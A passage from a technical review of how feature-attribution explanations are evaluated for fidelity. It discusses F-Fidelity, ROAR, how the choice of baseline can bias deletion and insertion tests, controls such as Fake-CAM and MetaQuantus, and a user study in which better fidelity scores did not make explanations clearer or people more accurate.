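*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) instead starts by fine-tuning the classifier on inputs with randomly chosen features masked, up to a fraction $\beta$ of the total, to adapt it to missing features. Because these masks do not depend on any attribution, they cannot leak which features an attribution selected, and the same fine-tuned network can be used to evaluate every method.

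The test then takes the $s$ highest-scoring features and removes a random part of them, measuring how much the accuracy falls. The share removed is

$$\alpha = \min\left(\alpha_0,\; \frac{\beta d}{s}\right),$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the share the evaluator wants to remove and $d$ is the number of features. Suppose there are 1,000 features, the top group has 500, $\alpha_0$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The test would have removed 250 features, but the cap reduces this to 100, the most that the network saw missing during fine-tuning. A second version removes low-scoring features, which should do little harm.

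To check the test, Zheng and colleagues made six versions of an attribution with increasing amounts of random noise and looked at whether each test ranked the less noisy versions higher. The table shows the results for removing top-ranked features from images, where 1 means the correct order and −1 the exact reverse. "Random part only" is an earlier test that removes part of the top group without fine-tuning the network.

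| Images and attribution | Ordinary removal | ROAR | Random part only | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, squared noisy gradients | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, squared noisy gradients | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM heatmaps almost exactly backwards on CIFAR-100. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to leakage through the masks and possible trouble with training. F-Fidelity did best, but in three of the four rows, removing only part of the top group was enough for a perfect score. Fine-tuning made a visible difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, where F-Fidelity still made mistakes.

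The problem also depends on the data and on which features the test removes. On both image datasets, all four tests got the order right when they removed the lowest-ranked features. On an LSTM that detects boiler faults, every test worked well when it removed the top features, but removing the lowest-ranked ones gave correlations of 0.22 for ordinary removal, 0.36 for ROAR and 0.86 for F-Fidelity. On film-review sentences, ordinary removal was already perfect, so F-Fidelity could not improve on it.

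Recognising noise added to an attribution is easier than ranking SHAP against DeepLIFT, since both may be reasonable and differ in subtle ways. The noise check also assumes that the original attribution was good, because noise cannot make a bad one much worse.

F-Fidelity has two other weaknesses. First, fine-tuning changes the network, though less than training a new one does. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, warns that training with random masks may make the test less faithful to what caused the original prediction. Second, removing only part of the top group can miss redundant features, such as the two words in the earlier example that were each enough for the spam filter to flag the message.

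*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes the model on masked text before anyone uses it, so the evaluator tests the same model that makes the predictions. The fine-tuning did not reduce performance on any of 16 datasets, but it cannot help someone who has to explain a model already in use.

### When the test and the method share a baseline

A removal test can favour one method even when the altered inputs cause no problems. For example, the linear network $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ outputs 5 at the input (1, 3). DeepLIFT with a reference of zero gives the scores (2, 3), while SHAP with background data that average (0, 2.5) gives (2, 0.5). Each set of scores is exactly right for its own baseline, and the two methods would give identical scores if they used the same one. Infidelity here is measured by removing $x_1$, $x_2$ or both with equal probability, and lower values are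 better in every row.

| Value that replaces removed features | Measure | DeepLIFT, zero reference | SHAP, background data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Infidelity | **0** | 4.17 |
| Zero | Deletion | **2.33** | 2.67 |
| Background average | Infidelity | 4.17 | **0** |
| Background average | Deletion | 4.00 | **3.50** |

DeepLIFT beats SHAP on both tests when removed features are replaced with zero, but SHAP wins both when they are replaced with the background average. Neither result shows which method describes the network better. Scoring both methods with both replacement values would reveal that the ranking depends on the replacement value.

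Something similar may have happened in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), which audited eight versions of Shapley values. The version with a zero baseline got the best deletion score, 0.11, while the others scored between 0.15 and 0.20. The paper does not state what value its deletion test substitutes for a removed feature. If that value was zero, the test favored the zero-baseline version.

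The overlap between method and test can go beyond the baseline. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) warns that some removal tests work so much like LIME that they mainly measure how similar a method is to the test. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that the Value Zeroing method should in theory be unbeatable on deletion and insertion tests that measure changes in probability, because it scores features by the effect of zeroing them. The paper instead counts how often the model's answer flips, which weakens this advantage.

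A method can optimise the test score directly, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does with insertion and deletion curves. A high score then shows that the optimisation worked. It is better evidence of fidelity if the attributions also score well on a different test. The paper therefore evaluates its attributions with two kinds of perturbation and with other measures.

### Controls for the measures

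Random attributions are the simplest control, but when a method fails to beat them, the reason can be unclear. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), SHAP's average insertion score was worse than that of random attributions. The test replaced features with random draws from a standard normal distribution, whereas SHAP usually replaces them with values from background data. SHAP may have ranked the features badly, or the test may have measured the effect of a different kind of removal from the one SHAP uses.

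A good score does not guarantee a good attribution either. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) discusses Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong heatmap that scores better than leading methods on existing measures. It marks almost the whole image as important, so a test that keeps only the marked pixels hardly changes the image.

A stricter check uses a network whose correct attributions are known. Sensitivity-N did best on Zhang and colleagues' colour-counting network, while insertion failed once the network responded unpredictably to unfamiliar colours. This is the clearest evidence that unfamiliar inputs can make a fidelity measure fail, although it comes from a single artificial network.

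*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduces MetaQuantus, which checks fidelity measures when the correct explanation is unknown. It tests whether a measure's scores stay about the same under minor noise and change clearly under heavy disruption. This can identify unreliable measures, but a measure that passes may still be biased. In the linear example above, infidelity changes little if the attribution scores change slightly and a lot if they become random, but the choice of replacement value still determines whether DeepLIFT or SHAP scores better.

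### Whether better scores help people

Even a valid fidelity score may not predict whether an explanation is useful. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested this in an audit published in April 2026. They used five datasets on health, credit, income and fraud, with a logistic regression and a tree ensemble for each. They compared eight versions of Shapley values that differed in how they filled in missing features. To run all eight under the same conditions, they trained neural networks to predict the Shapley values in a single step.

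Thirty-seven people, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. They saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, and short reasons generated from those values. Control reviews had no explanation. Participants decided whether each case was a risk, then rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The analysis accounted for differences between participants and in case difficulty.

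No version reliably improved accuracy, but several made people more confident. The table shows four of the eight versions. The odds ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each version with showing no explanation, and the odds ratios for clarity compare each version with the average explanation. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Version of Shapley values | Deletion (low is better) | Insertion (high is better) | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
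|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | **0.11** | 0.88 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Background cases with chosen model outputs | 0.18 | **0.95** | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| Each missing feature drawn independently | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.20 | **1.52** |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.99 | **1.58** | 1.23 |

People found the two versions with the best deletion and insertion scores the least clear. Across individual cases, none of the standard measures was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated credit on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume that such explanations are easier to use.

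The audit shows that deletion and insertion scores poorly predict how people will respond to an explanation. It does not show that the fidelity scores were wrong, because clarity is a judgement about how an explanation reads, and a faithful explanation of a complicated model may well be confusing.

The accuracy results are also imprecise. The odds ratio for the zero baseline is 1.04 with a standard error of 0.20, which is compatible with values from about 0.7 to 1.5, so a moderate benefit or harm is still possible.

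Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which people rely too heavily on a machine's output. Participants were much less accurate when the model's score was far from the truth, which suggests that many followed the score. The rise in confidence may have had little to do with the quality of the explanations. The neural networks identified the top feature correctly only 63% of the time for the conditional version, which raised confidence most, and 53% of the time for a version based on counterfactuals, which raised it almost as much.

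The audit did not include LIME or DeepLIFT, and its models were not neural networks, so it cannot show which of the three methods helps people most.
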